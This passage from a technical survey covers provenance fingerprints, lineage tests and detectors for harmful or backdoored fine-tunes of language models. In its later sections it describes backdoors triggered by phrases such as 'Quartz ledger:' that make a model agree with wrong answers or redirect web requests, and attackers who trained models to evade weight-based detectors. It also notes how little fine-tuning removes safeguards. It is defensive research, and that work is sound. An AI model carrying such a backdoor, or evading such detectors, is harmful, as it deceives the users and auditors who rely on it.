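*ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead marks a model by removing answers it knew. The researchers selected 100 questions that a model answered confidently and trained it to avoid those answers. A suspect model matches on a question if it gives the old answer a probability below 0.001, or if its own answer has practically no wording in common with the old one. The prompts look normal, and there is no fixed response to discover. However, a model can lack an answer for many other reasons. The researchers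 set their thresholds so that the unmarked models they tried caused almost no false alarms, but a much weaker model might fail many of the questions without having been marked.

The newest design gives the model a second, secret way to encode its vocabulary. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. *SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) created a secret random embedding for every token, then trained Qwen3-8B to understand text in either encoding and to name its watermark when asked in the secret one. A tester has to feed embeddings directly into the model, which ordinary chat services don't allow, so SAME suits a downloaded model or a cooperative host better than an illegal chatbot.

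### Survival after fine-tuning and merging

The table shows the share of triggers that still worked after LoRA fine-tuning on three public instruction sets, as reported in *CTCC*. Before fine-tuning, at least 90% of the triggers worked for each of the three designs.

| Fingerprint | Model | Alpaca (52,000 examples) | ShareGPT (6,000) | Dolly (15,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
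| | Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Mistral | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | All three | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CTCC | Llama 2 | 41% | 91% | 97% |
| | Llama 3 | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| | Mistral | 100% | 78% | 100% |

Chain & Hash did worst, which fits the explanation above. Its triggers are ordinary questions, and instruction datasets consist largely of ordinary questions with sensible answers. CTCC's weakest results on Llama 3 and Mistral came after training on ShareGPT, whose longer conversations resemble CTCC's triggers more closely than single requests do. CTCC's result on Llama 2 after training on Alpaca does not fit this pattern.

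Planting more answers seems to help the signature survive fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues found that 51% to 64% of planted answers survived LoRA fine-tuning on Llama 3 when 100 were planted, compared with 89% to 92% when 500 were planted. On Qwen2.5, 97% or more survived even with 100.

KinGuard's scores after the same kind of fine-tuning ranged from 62% to 100%. These are AUROC values, so they are not comparable with the other scores, which are shares of triggers. An unmarked Llama 2 scored 55%, so KinGuard's lowest result, 62% on Llama 2, is weak evidence of a fingerprint.

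ForgetMark faded as training continued, because the model relearned what it had forgotten. In the probability test, the share of matching questions fell from 100% to 87% after 1,000 steps, 61% after 5,000 and 23% after 20,000. The test that used only the answers gave slightly lower figures.

SAME had the best results after fine-tuning. The model output its watermark every time after training on each of eight datasets, which included maths, code and news classification. Song and colleagues compare this with older trigger methods that worked between 11% and 100% of the time. But they planted those older marks using each task's own data and did not fine-tune the models again afterwards, so the comparison is weak evidence of which mark lasts longest.

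They also propose testing with any question written in the private vocabulary, but the evidence for this test is weaker. After fine-tuning, the model answered 28% of multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly in the private encoding, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A purpose-built erasure method suppressed the private vocabulary but also damaged the model's normal answers, and both recovered together when ordinary training resumed.

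Merging produces a different ranking. In the ForgetMark study, Xu and colleagues merged marked copies of Mistral with the developer's chat version. They tried task arithmetic, which adds up the models' scaled weight differences, and TIES, which first discards small changes and resolves conflicts between the rest. Each cell gives the result for task arithmetic, then for TIES.

| Marked model's share of the merge | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash | ForgetMark |
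|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% / 100% | 90% / 10% | 100% / 100% |
| 70% | 100% / 100% | 70% / 10% | 100% / 100% |
| 50% | 87.5% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| 30% | 0% / 75% | 0% / 0% | 89% / 100% |
| 10% | 0% / 62.5% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 100% |

ForgetMark's signature survived merging almost intact until the marked model became a small part of the mixture, but fine-tuning wore it away. KinGuard's score stayed near 100% in every merge its developers tried. Song and colleagues did not test merging.

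Quantization, the most common change among the uncensored models described earlier, did little harm to these fingerprints. At 4 bits, Instructional Fingerprinting and CTCC still worked on 99% to 100% of triggers, and Chain & Hash on 70% to 90%. Removing a fifth of Llama 2's weights, however, destroyed Instructional Fingerprinting and left CTCC working on 65% to 91% of triggers, depending on the pruning method.

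All the fine-tuning in these tests used harmless data, except for one of the eight datasets for SAME, which consists of harmful requests. The model still refused all of those requests after training on that dataset, so this was not a test of malicious fine-tuning either.

### Conflicting results for the same fingerprint

Instructional Fingerprinting survives almost perfectly in some tests and vanishes in others, partly because the tests used different versions. According to *CTCC*, the near-perfect figures in the original paper come from a version that can be tested only with the suspect model's weights and a saved add-on module. The version that needs only queries kept about 40% of its triggers in the same paper. The later studies also planted the fingerprint with LoRA instead of training all the weights, which may have made it weaker from the start.

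The base model matters at least as much. In the *CTCC* fine-tuning tests, the same fingerprint and Alpaca training gave 100% on Mistral and 0% on both Llama models. None of the papers explains why.

The effect of the data is less regular, and the number of examples is a poor guide to the damage. On Mistral, 6,000 ShareGPT conversations did more damage than 52,000 Alpaca examples. Xu and colleagues found the opposite in their KinGuard tests on Qwen2.5, where 87.5% of triggers survived fine-tuning on ShareGPT and 12.5% survived fine-tuning on Alpaca.

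Training length probably explains another disagreement, over whether triggers survive fine-tuning on Qwen2.5. The KinGuard tests trained for two passes through each dataset, and some triggers survived every time. Yue and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, and no triggers survived, even with only 1,000 examples. The two studies may have differed in other ways too. In the KinGuard tests, Chain & Hash worked perfectly on Qwen2.5 before fine-tuning, but it never worked on that model for Yue and colleagues, so at least one set-up had a problem unrelated to durability.

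Results on merging also conflict. Instructional Fingerprinting survived TIES merging on Mistral in the ForgetMark study, but *CTCC* reports that the method failed when the researchers merged Llama 2 with a mathematics model.

The percentages also look more precise than they are, because these tests of Instructional Fingerprinting used only eight planted pairs. A rate of 12.5% means one match, and 37.5% means three. If each pair had a 1% chance of matching by accident, one match in eight would have a p-value of about 0.08. Three matches would have a p-value of about 0.00005, so a fingerprint that "fell to 37.5%" would still identify the model.

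These studies also don't independently confirm one another, because CTCC, KinGuard, ForgetMark, PREE and EverTracer come from overlapping teams, and their papers repeat many of the same figures for the older designs. A separate team, Aremu and colleagues, ran the retest described earlier, which included an adapted version of the "@@@" method. They found no mark that stayed reliable against someone who controlled the weights.

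### Signatures read from the weights

When a suspect model is available for download, an investigator can look for a signature in its weights without querying the model. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) describes such a signature for models that pass from one contributor to another. Each contributor adds a mark with a private key and can later check for it without the original model or anyone else's key.

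A mark is a string of 32 bits. For each bit *r*, the key selects a group of weights *G*ᵣ and gives each weight a random sign *φ*, either +1 or −1. The detector adds up the signed weights:

$$z_r=\sum_{(i,j)\in G_r}\phi_{ij}W_{ij}$$

A positive sum encodes 1 and a negative sum encodes 0. To write a bit, the contributor nudges weights in the group until the sum has the right sign and is at least 0.5 from zero. Later fine-tuning changes the weights without regard to the secret signs, so its effects on the sum tend to cancel out. Each bit is also stored in several weight matrices, and the detector counts copies more heavily when their sums are far from zero.

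The researchers built chains in which four contributors marked a model in turn, with full fine-tuning on medical, legal or mathematical data between marks. The detector recovered every bit of all four marks at the end of every chain. In a separate test, it recovered twelve marks from a single model. Average accuracy on three general benchmarks fell from 47.5% for the original model to 47.3% after four marks and three rounds of fine-tuning.

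A wrong key should match each bit half the time, so the binomial formula applies again. Zhang and colleagues accept a claim if at least 24 of the 32 bits match. A wrong key has about a 0.35% chance of passing, and they observed one false match in 200 attempts. A stricter threshold would reject few genuine marks, since these usually match completely. Even after 4-bit quantization, which did more damage than 8-bit, each mark kept at least 29 bits. A wrong key would match that many only about once in 800,000 attempts.

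Such checks with wrong keys are essential. ELLMark, an older design, recovered 80% of its bits in the same chains with the right key, but also 77% with wrong keys. At the threshold of 24 bits, it accepted 88% of false claims.

Randomly pruning 60% of the weights reduced one of LineageMark's marks to 27 bits, and fine-tuning at 2,000 times the normal learning rate reduced one to 25. The researchers tested only OPT models with at most 1.3 billion parameters and did not test merging. The marks do not record the order in which contributors worked. A contributor would need to register the key and the bits in advance, because anyone can pick a key afterwards and claim whatever bits it produces.

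Someone who fine-tunes a model for crime has no reason to add their own signature to it. But if they started from a marked model, the marks of earlier contributors should still be there, and an investigator could use them to identify which branch of a model family the harmful version came from. This works only for models whose developers planted signatures before release. Many open models carry none, so investigators have to rely on ancestry tests that don't need one.

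## Tracing a model's ancestry without a planted mark

Every training run leaves accidental features in a model's weights, and fine-tuning usually preserves most of them. Ancestry tests look for these features or their effects. The most reliable tests need the weights of both the suspect model and its possible ancestor. Others need only a service's replies, or text from an unknown source, but they are less accurate or need much more data.

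### Why related models stay alike

Before training starts, a developer fills the model's weights with random numbers. Much of the model consists of layers of hidden units, each of which computes one number from the layer's input. If two units in a layer swap places, along with all their connections, the model's output stays the same. Which unit ends up with which function therefore depends on chance. Unit 57 might respond to dates in one model, while the nearest equivalent in a second model trained on the same data might be unit 8,204.

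Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights, so unit 57 stays where it is and usually keeps much of its function. Most fine-tuning is also very short compared with the original training. Removing a model's safeguards takes especially little fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that even models built to resist tampering have withstood only several hundred training steps in outside tests.

### A test with both sets of weights

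*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. Models trained separately count as independent even if they used the same data, or if one was trained from scratch on the other's output.

The test uses the matrix that feeds the hidden units in each layer. Each of its *h* rows holds the incoming weights of one unit. For each layer, the tester does the following:

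1. Compute the cosine similarity between every row of one model's matrix and every row of the other's. It is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and 0 for rows at right angles.
2. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Row *i* of the first model gets the partner *π*(*i*) in the second.
3. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation, *r*, which measures how closely the pairing follows the original order of the rows.
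4. Convert *r* into a p-value through the statistic *t*.

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)},\qquad t=r\sqrt{\frac{h-2}{1-r^2}}$$

In related models, most rows pair with the row in the same position, so *r* is close to 1. In independent models, every pairing is equally likely, so *r* is close to 0 and *t* follows Student's t-distribution with *h* − 2 degrees of freedom. Even a small correlation is strong evidence because the layers are wide. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units in each layer, so a correlation of 0.05 gives *t* ≈ 5.25 and a p-value below one in ten million.

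Fisher's method then combines the p-values from all *L* layers. Under the null hypothesis, −2 times the sum of their natural logarithms follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*L* degrees of freedom.

The p-value is valid whatever data the developers used, as long as the training of one of the models treated all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. A developer who knows how their own model was trained therefore doesn't have to trust the other model's supplier.

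Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, and it identified all 69 related pairs. The most heavily retrained model, Llemma, was trained on about 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's original training, yet its p-value against Llama 2 was too small for the computer to represent (below 10⁻³⁰⁷). The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Llama 2 70B. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data, and the test found no relationship.

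This version fails if someone has reordered the hidden units, and it requires both models to have the same architecture. A second version removes both limitations. In most current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and any reordering must move both together. The tester therefore pairs the two models' units twice, once using the signals from each set, and checks whether the pairings agree. Nobody has proved that the result is an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs and was practically zero for every related pair. The test still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced a layer's hidden units and retrained them from scratch.

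The second version also works on pruned models. It identified which layers Meta kept from Llama 3.1 8B when pruning that model to make Llama 3.2 3B.

### From pairs to family trees

Both versions show only that two models are related, not whether one is the parent of the other or both share a common ancestor. An investigator who wants to see what fine-tuning changed needs to know this, because the weight difference is informative only if it is measured from the right parent.

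*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) presents a method for recovering which models descend from which, using only their weights. It represents a base model and its descendants as a tree, with an arrow from each parent to each of its children, and a collection of models as a set of such trees. The distance between two models' weights can suggest that they are neighbours in a tree, but it is the same in both directions, so identifying the parent requires other evidence. The method assumes that all the models in a tree share an architecture and that each has a single parent.

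In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (USENIX Security 2026), Shang, Li and colleagues check a claimed lineage using both the models' weights and their knowledge. They measure how fine-tuning changed the parameters, use test inputs to summarise each model's knowledge as a list of numbers, and check whether the changes in knowledge add up along the supposed line of descent. A false claim of descent would therefore have to fit both the weights and the knowledge to pass. They report reliable results for image classifiers, image generators and language models.

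### Comparing how models process text

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing two models' internal states on the same text is an unreliable test of common ancestry. Seven unrelated base models had similarity scores between 0.61 and 0.80, although an older method, REEF, treats anything above 0.5 as a sign of common origin. When random weights replaced the trained ones, the average fell to 0.46. Models trained on similar text evidently represent it in similar ways. One Qwen3 model even resembled an unrelated Qwen2.5 model slightly more than it resembled its own chat version.

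Their alternative, TrFP, compares how the internal state changes from layer to layer. If **h**⁽ˡ⁾ is the state after layer *l*, with **h**⁽⁰⁾ the state before the first layer, TrFP records three numbers for each layer and each test text:

$$\rho^{(l)}=\frac{\lVert \mathbf h^{(l+1)}-\mathbf h^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf h^{(l)}\rVert},\qquad \delta^{(l)}=\rho^{(l)}-\rho^{(l-1)},\qquad e^{(l)}=\lVert \mathbf h^{(l+1)}-\mathbf h^{(0)}\rVert$$

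The tester calculates three numbers for each layer: the relative size of the layer's update, the change in that size since the previous layer, and the total distance from the starting state. All three depend only on lengths, so reordering the units does not change them. The tester standardises the numbers over about 200 private texts and calculates the average cosine similarity between the two models. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a match.

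In a test with 56 models from seven families, TrFP correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The table compares its scores with those of REEF and direct weight comparison.

| Change to the model | Direct comparison of weights | REEF | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, up to 13 billion tokens | 0.93–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning, 500–700 billion tokens | 0.51–0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
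| Pruning to 1.3 or 2.7 billion parameters | 0.02–0.03 | 0.42–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Quantization | Not applicable | 0.73–0.85 | 0.83–0.92 |
| Merging of three models | 1.00 | 0.89–0.93 | 0.80–0.81 |
| None (average for unrelated models) | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

REEF gives some pruned models a lower score than it gives the average unrelated pair. TrFP separates related from unrelated models much better, but one pruned model scored 0.91 before fine-tuning and almost 1.00 after it. This is odd, because further training should not bring a model back towards its ancestor.

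Tang and colleagues also trained two models to lower their TrFP scores. The scores stayed above 0.5 on the private texts, which the training had not used. But TrFP gives no p-value, and it needs access to the suspect model's internal states, so it cannot test an ordinary chat service.

### A ready-made tool

Cisco, the network equipment company, has released a free program called the Model Provenance Kit, which combines several weaker signals. It first compares the models' published specifications, which settles the easy cases. If these are inconclusive, it examines the weights for five things:

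- the geometric relationships between token embeddings;
- the sizes of those embeddings, which partly reflect how common each word was in the training data;
- the small normalization layers, which change little in fine-tuning;
- the way the size of the weights varies from layer to layer;
- the similarity of the weights themselves in corresponding layers.

The program combines these into a score from 0 to 1, with 0.70 as the threshold for a match. It leaves out tokenizer similarity because unrelated developers often use the same tokenizer.

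Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models. It misclassified four, all involving drastic changes such as reducing a 12-layer model to four narrower layers or rebuilding the vocabulary. It correctly matched every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized model to its relative. A user can also check one model against a database of about 150 base models, which is useful when an investigator finds an altered model of unknown origin.

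### Testing a service through its replies

If the suspect model is behind a chat service, the investigator can compare its replies with those of a possible parent. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send both models the same random prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to guess, and record how often the first tokens of their replies match. They also measure how often the suspect's first tokens match those of control models that are not its ancestors. They conclude that the candidate is the parent only if it matches the suspect significantly more often than every control does, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

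The number of prompts needed depends on how much more often the suspect agrees with the candidate than with the closest control. Suppose it agrees with the candidate on 50% of prompts and with the control on 40%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, 100 prompts would give a p-value of about 0.08, and 1,000 prompts about 3 in a million. Detecting a gap of this size therefore takes at least several hundred prompts, which is practical because each reply can be a single token.

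On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90–95% of the parents the method identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parents. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

The p-value here covers only chance variation between prompts. Two unrelated models could still behave alike because their developers used similar data. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of Code Llama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed from Llama 2's more than those of two unrelated models did. More prompts would not correct this kind of error, but better controls might.

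*Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test that also needs only text replies from the suspect, though it uses the source model's next-token scores to design the queries. Its developers, like Nikolić and colleagues, assume that nobody has adapted the service to evade the test.

#### Using the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives exact p-values without access to the suspect model's weights. It relies on models memorizing recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model should not favour the examples that came late in somebody else's run.

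The developer takes a random sample of training examples *x*ᵢ, each with its position *t*ᵢ in the training order, and calculates the rank correlation

$$\phi=\text{Spearman}\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x_i)},\ t_i\right)$$

The reference is an unrelated model, which corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. If the suspect is unrelated too, *φ* should be close to zero, and the p-value follows from the same t-distribution as before.

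The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. The experiments used 100,000 tokens for descendants of Pythia and 5 million for descendants of OLMo, another open model. At 64 tokens per example, that is about 1,600 and 78,000 examples. With 78,000 examples, a correlation of 0.02 has a p-value of about one in 100 million.

The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of the 41 fine-tuned models, some of which were averages of several others. Three of the Pythia models had p-values above 10⁻⁵, and these three had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test needs the probability that the suspect model assigns to each example, but a rough estimate from the model's text replies also worked.

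It also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model. According to the documentation, the model was trained on data without duplicates, but its probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

The main obstacle is that usually only the developer knows the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who do not want to publish the full order could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

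### When only text is available

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to recognise a model from its text alone. One approach counts the eight-token phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data, and checks whether later parts match more often. They write in the paper's summary that this takes several hundred thousand tokens, but for text from an unaltered Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and fell below 0.05 only with 1.28 million. The method might help estimate how much of a platform's text comes from a model, but it cannot identify the source of text as short as a phishing email.

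The other approach works on much shorter texts. The developer repeats the last part of training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under these copies. With very small models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. But the test lost power, even with 32,000 tokens, after the model was fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

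For OLMo 2 7B, the researchers report a median p-value of 0.0014 from 640 tokens. This is probably far too low, because they estimated the normal variation from only two copies. A t-distribution, which accounts for the small sample, would give about 0.12 instead. More copies would help, but each one requires repeating about 1% of the original training.

### Watermarks that pass through training data

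A model trained on another model's watermarked output can pick up the watermark without inheriting any weights, as in sampling-based distillation. This can happen unintentionally, for example when someone fine-tunes an open model on answers from another developer's closed model. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2024) calls watermarked text "radioactive" because it leaves traces of the watermark in models trained on it.

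They generated 100,000 instructions and answers with the chat version of Llama 2 7B, marked some of them with a green-list watermark, and fine-tuned the original Llama 7B on the mixture. Despite their names, the two model families have separate origins, and Zhu and colleagues' test found no relationship between their base models (p = 0.60). Comparing weights would therefore not have revealed that one model was trained on the other's output.

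The watermark left by this training is usually too faint to find in the new model's ordinary output. In this scheme, each pair of tokens has its own green list, so the model learns a preference only after pairs that occurred in the watermarked data. Sander and colleagues therefore feed the model other watermarked text from the same source and check whether it predicts green tokens more often than expected by chance. With access to the model's predictions, they obtained a p-value below one in 100,000 when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked. With access only to its replies, they needed about 10% watermarked data and around 1.5 million tokens of output. When they knew which texts were in the training data, 1% watermarked data was enough in both cases.

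The tester has to count each repeated combination of tokens only once, as in ordinary green-list detection, and ignore any combination already in the prompt. Including combinations from the prompt produced p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never seen watermarked text.

The trace survived some further training. In a model fine-tuned on 10% watermarked data, a second round of fine-tuning on human text weakened it, raising the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. As with distilled watermarks, detection also depends on how many preceding tokens set each green list. In one comparison, the trace was very easy to detect with one token but almost undetectable with four.

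This test complements an ancestry test. An investigator can use the weights to identify the base model someone started from, and a watermark trace to find where some of the training data came from. The developer may have acquired that data innocently, however. Many developers train on other models' answers, and some do so without knowing it because the people they pay to write examples use chatbots.

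### Several parents, new architectures and large collections

Merged models have more than one parent, which most ancestry methods do not handle well. TrFP recognised all three parents of the merged model in its test, but its scores do not show how much each one contributed. Casper and colleagues list measuring these contributions as an unsolved problem, along with recovering family trees that include merges. Merging complicates tracing harmful models because someone can merge an uncensored model with a harmless one, and the result is related to both.

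Zhu and colleagues' second version and TrFP can compare models of different sizes when one inherited parts of the other. A new model trained from scratch on an old one's output has no inherited structure to find. If the old model's output was watermarked, a trace of that watermark might be the only evidence of the new model's ancestry.

The size of public collections is another problem. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, according to Cisco, and comparing every pair would take about two trillion comparisons. Checking each model against 150 base models would take 300 million, and thousands of new models may need to be added every day. Small fingerprints make this more feasible. TrFP's fingerprints take up less than 0.3 megabytes each, so two million would fit on an ordinary hard drive, although producing them would require running every model once.

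Even rare errors add up over 300 million comparisons. TrFP made no mistakes on 672 unrelated pairs, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.4%, which would mean 1.2 million false matches. Zhu and colleagues' first test can use a far stricter threshold because its p-values for related models are so small. At a threshold of one in a trillion, the expected number of false matches would be 0.0003. A hub could therefore use a quick fingerprint to find likely relatives and the exact test to confirm them, at least where the architectures match.

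## Telling a harmful fine-tune from a harmless one

Once an ancestry test has identified the base model, an investigator can easily show that the suspect model differs from it. Telling whether the change was harmful is much harder, and the right method depends on the kind of harm. A backdoored model misbehaves only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt, whereas a model whose refusals have been removed will answer harmful requests from anyone. Research on interpreting weight differences has mostly looked for backdoors, although Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored models whose refusals were removed openly.

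### Checks that detect any change

The simplest check is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different code, so an investigator can detect any change by comparing the suspect file's hash with the one the developer published. A digital signature also shows who supplied the file. Neither check shows how the model behaves. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a malicious model can come with a correct checksum. A hash also changes when someone merely quantizes a model, so it would flag thousands of copies that nobody had retrained.

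An investigator who can only query a chat service can't hash the model's files, but can test whether a fragile watermark, which breaks when the weights change, is still intact. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) contrasts fragile watermarks with the robust ones that developers use to prove ownership. Early methods were for classifiers, such as models that recognize road signs. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) adjusts ordinary training samples until a small change to the model would alter its predictions for them. The owner later sends these samples to the hosted model, and a different prediction shows that somebody has changed it.

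*Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) proposed similar marks for language models. The methods that researchers have since tested on language models search for prompts whose replies are unusually sensitive to changes in the weights, without planting a mark. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that make the last layer's input large. If a layer multiplies its input *h* by a weight matrix *W*, then changing the matrix by Δ*W* changes the output by Δ*Wh*, which tends to be larger when *h* is larger.

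For each prompt, the owner records every token the original model could plausibly produce at certain positions in its reply. If the suspect model produces any other token at one of those positions, the owner considers the model altered. With five prompts, Bai and colleagues detected fine-tuning, compression and backdoors at least 99.2% of the time.

A service can also change its replies without touching the weights, by adjusting the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, allow for this. If the original model gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, a change of temperature turns it into

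$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

for some positive number *β*. Suppose that three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With *β* = 2 they become 78%, 20% and 2%. No temperature makes the third token the most common, so if it dominates the replies, the weights must have changed. With five prompts, the method detected up to 98.8% of cases in which the only change was very light LoRA fine-tuning.

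These tests cannot distinguish a medical fine-tune from a malicious one, because they only check whether the weights have changed. The theory behind *ESF* treats the change as random noise with no particular direction. The tests are still useful for catching a host that has secretly replaced a model with a cheaper or altered version.

### Finding a backdoor's trigger in the weights

Learning what a change does requires examining the weight difference more closely. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The models answered questions about capital cities and normally gave the right answer even if the user suggested a wrong one. The backdoored versions agreed with the wrong suggestion whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

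The auditor has the suspect's weights, the base model and six clean fine-tunes of that base. Five of these serve for calibration and the sixth as a reference. The clean models need not have been trained for the same task as the suspect. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's.** This gives a difference Δ*W* for each weight matrix.
2. **Find out how each token looks to each layer.** The auditor runs the base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral sentence openings, and averages the input that reaches each layer. Call this average *x*(*k*) for token *k*.
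3. **Measure how strongly the difference acts on each token.** For the *m* matrices that receive this input in one part of a layer, the score is

$$S(k)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert \Delta W_j\,x(k)\rVert$$

4. **Compare the score with normal variation.** The five calibration models form ten pairs. Repeating the calculation for each pair gives the token a mean score *μ*(*k*) and a standard deviation *s*(*k*), and the suspect's score becomes

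$$z(k)=\frac{S(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

5. **Pick the token with the highest *z* anywhere in the early layers.** Punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters do not count.

The fourth step is essential because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to affect the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar tested three trigger phrases both with and without calibration, and the method recovered all three with it and none without it.

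After fixing the statistic, Khilar applied it to new trigger phrases. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, eight of them versions of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. The 14 models used only six different phrases, so the result is less broad than it would be with 14 different phrases.

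The same score can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. In one test, it flagged all 50 backdoored models and none of the six clean ones when adjusted for the overall size of each model's weight changes. Without the adjustment, it flagged two of the clean models. Because the test included only six clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 40% even with the adjustment.

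None of the models had more than 0.5 billion parameters, and Khilar notes that another weight-based detector fell from an AUROC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The method also failed against an attacker who knew the statistic and trained the model to keep it low. It identified neither of the two triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Even a correct result gives only a clue to the trigger, so the auditor still has to run the model with likely phrases to find out what the backdoor does.

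### Reading what a change makes the model write

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for a backdoor's effect instead of its trigger in Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model fine-tuned to write code for web requests. When the prompt contained a trigger phrase, the backdoored versions wrote code that contacted a different host, for example one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

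A script condensed each model's weight difference into a page of 80 rows. For half of the page, it fed each of 115 tokens from sample answers to the last feed-forward block (one of the two main parts of a layer) in both the base and fine-tuned models, then listed the tokens that the fine-tuned model's block favoured more. In one row, the change favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". This had happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes.

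GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read the page along with six sample tasks and a brief stating what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It then estimated the probability that the fine-tuning did anything else relevant to security. An estimate above 50% counted as a flag.

| Models reviewed | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers fine-tuned | 40 of 47 |
| Clean, all layers fine-tuned | 7 of 320 |
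| The same 47 backdoored models, with a brief that allows the new host | 1 of 47 |
| Backdoored with LoRA | 0 of 48 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |

The reviewer described the redirect correctly in all 40 models it flagged in the first row. The third row matters most for judging intent, because it used the same weights as the first row and changed only the stated purpose. A company moving its services to a new domain might ask for this behaviour, so whether a change is harmful depends partly on facts that are not in the weights. Bulut assumed that the brief was accurate. For a model found on Hugging Face, the nearest equivalent of the brief is its maker's description, which could be vague, missing or false.

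The failure on LoRA is a serious gap because so many people fine-tune that way. In these tests LoRA changed only the attention layers, so the half of the page covering the feed-forward block was empty. The later rows suggest the method works mainly for the kind of backdoor it was built to find. A short rule-based script that read the same pages also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones, so the language model's clearest advantage was fewer false alarms.

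False alarms were a bigger problem for Tanveer's scanner, which combines weight comparison with tests that run the model. It correctly labelled four of five backdoored models. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", but it gave all 17 clean models the same label, so a "suspicious" result did not help users tell backdoored models from clean ones.

### Recovering the subject of the training

Backdoor detectors look for one suspicious rule. An investigator may also want to know what the training data were about, since a model trained on thousands of phishing emails may contain no hidden rule.

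Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split each weight difference into its main directions using a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are directions in the layer's output and input, and *σ*ᵢ is the strength of each pair. For an input *a*, fine-tuning changes the output by the sum of *σ*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ·*a*)*u*ᵢ, so the output usually changes most along the *u*ᵢ with the largest strengths. The researchers keep the top 20 from each of two matrices per layer. They run ordinary chats through the model, record how closely its internal activations align with each direction, and flag any later chat whose alignment falls outside the recorded range.

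If *n* ordinary chats arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 chats.

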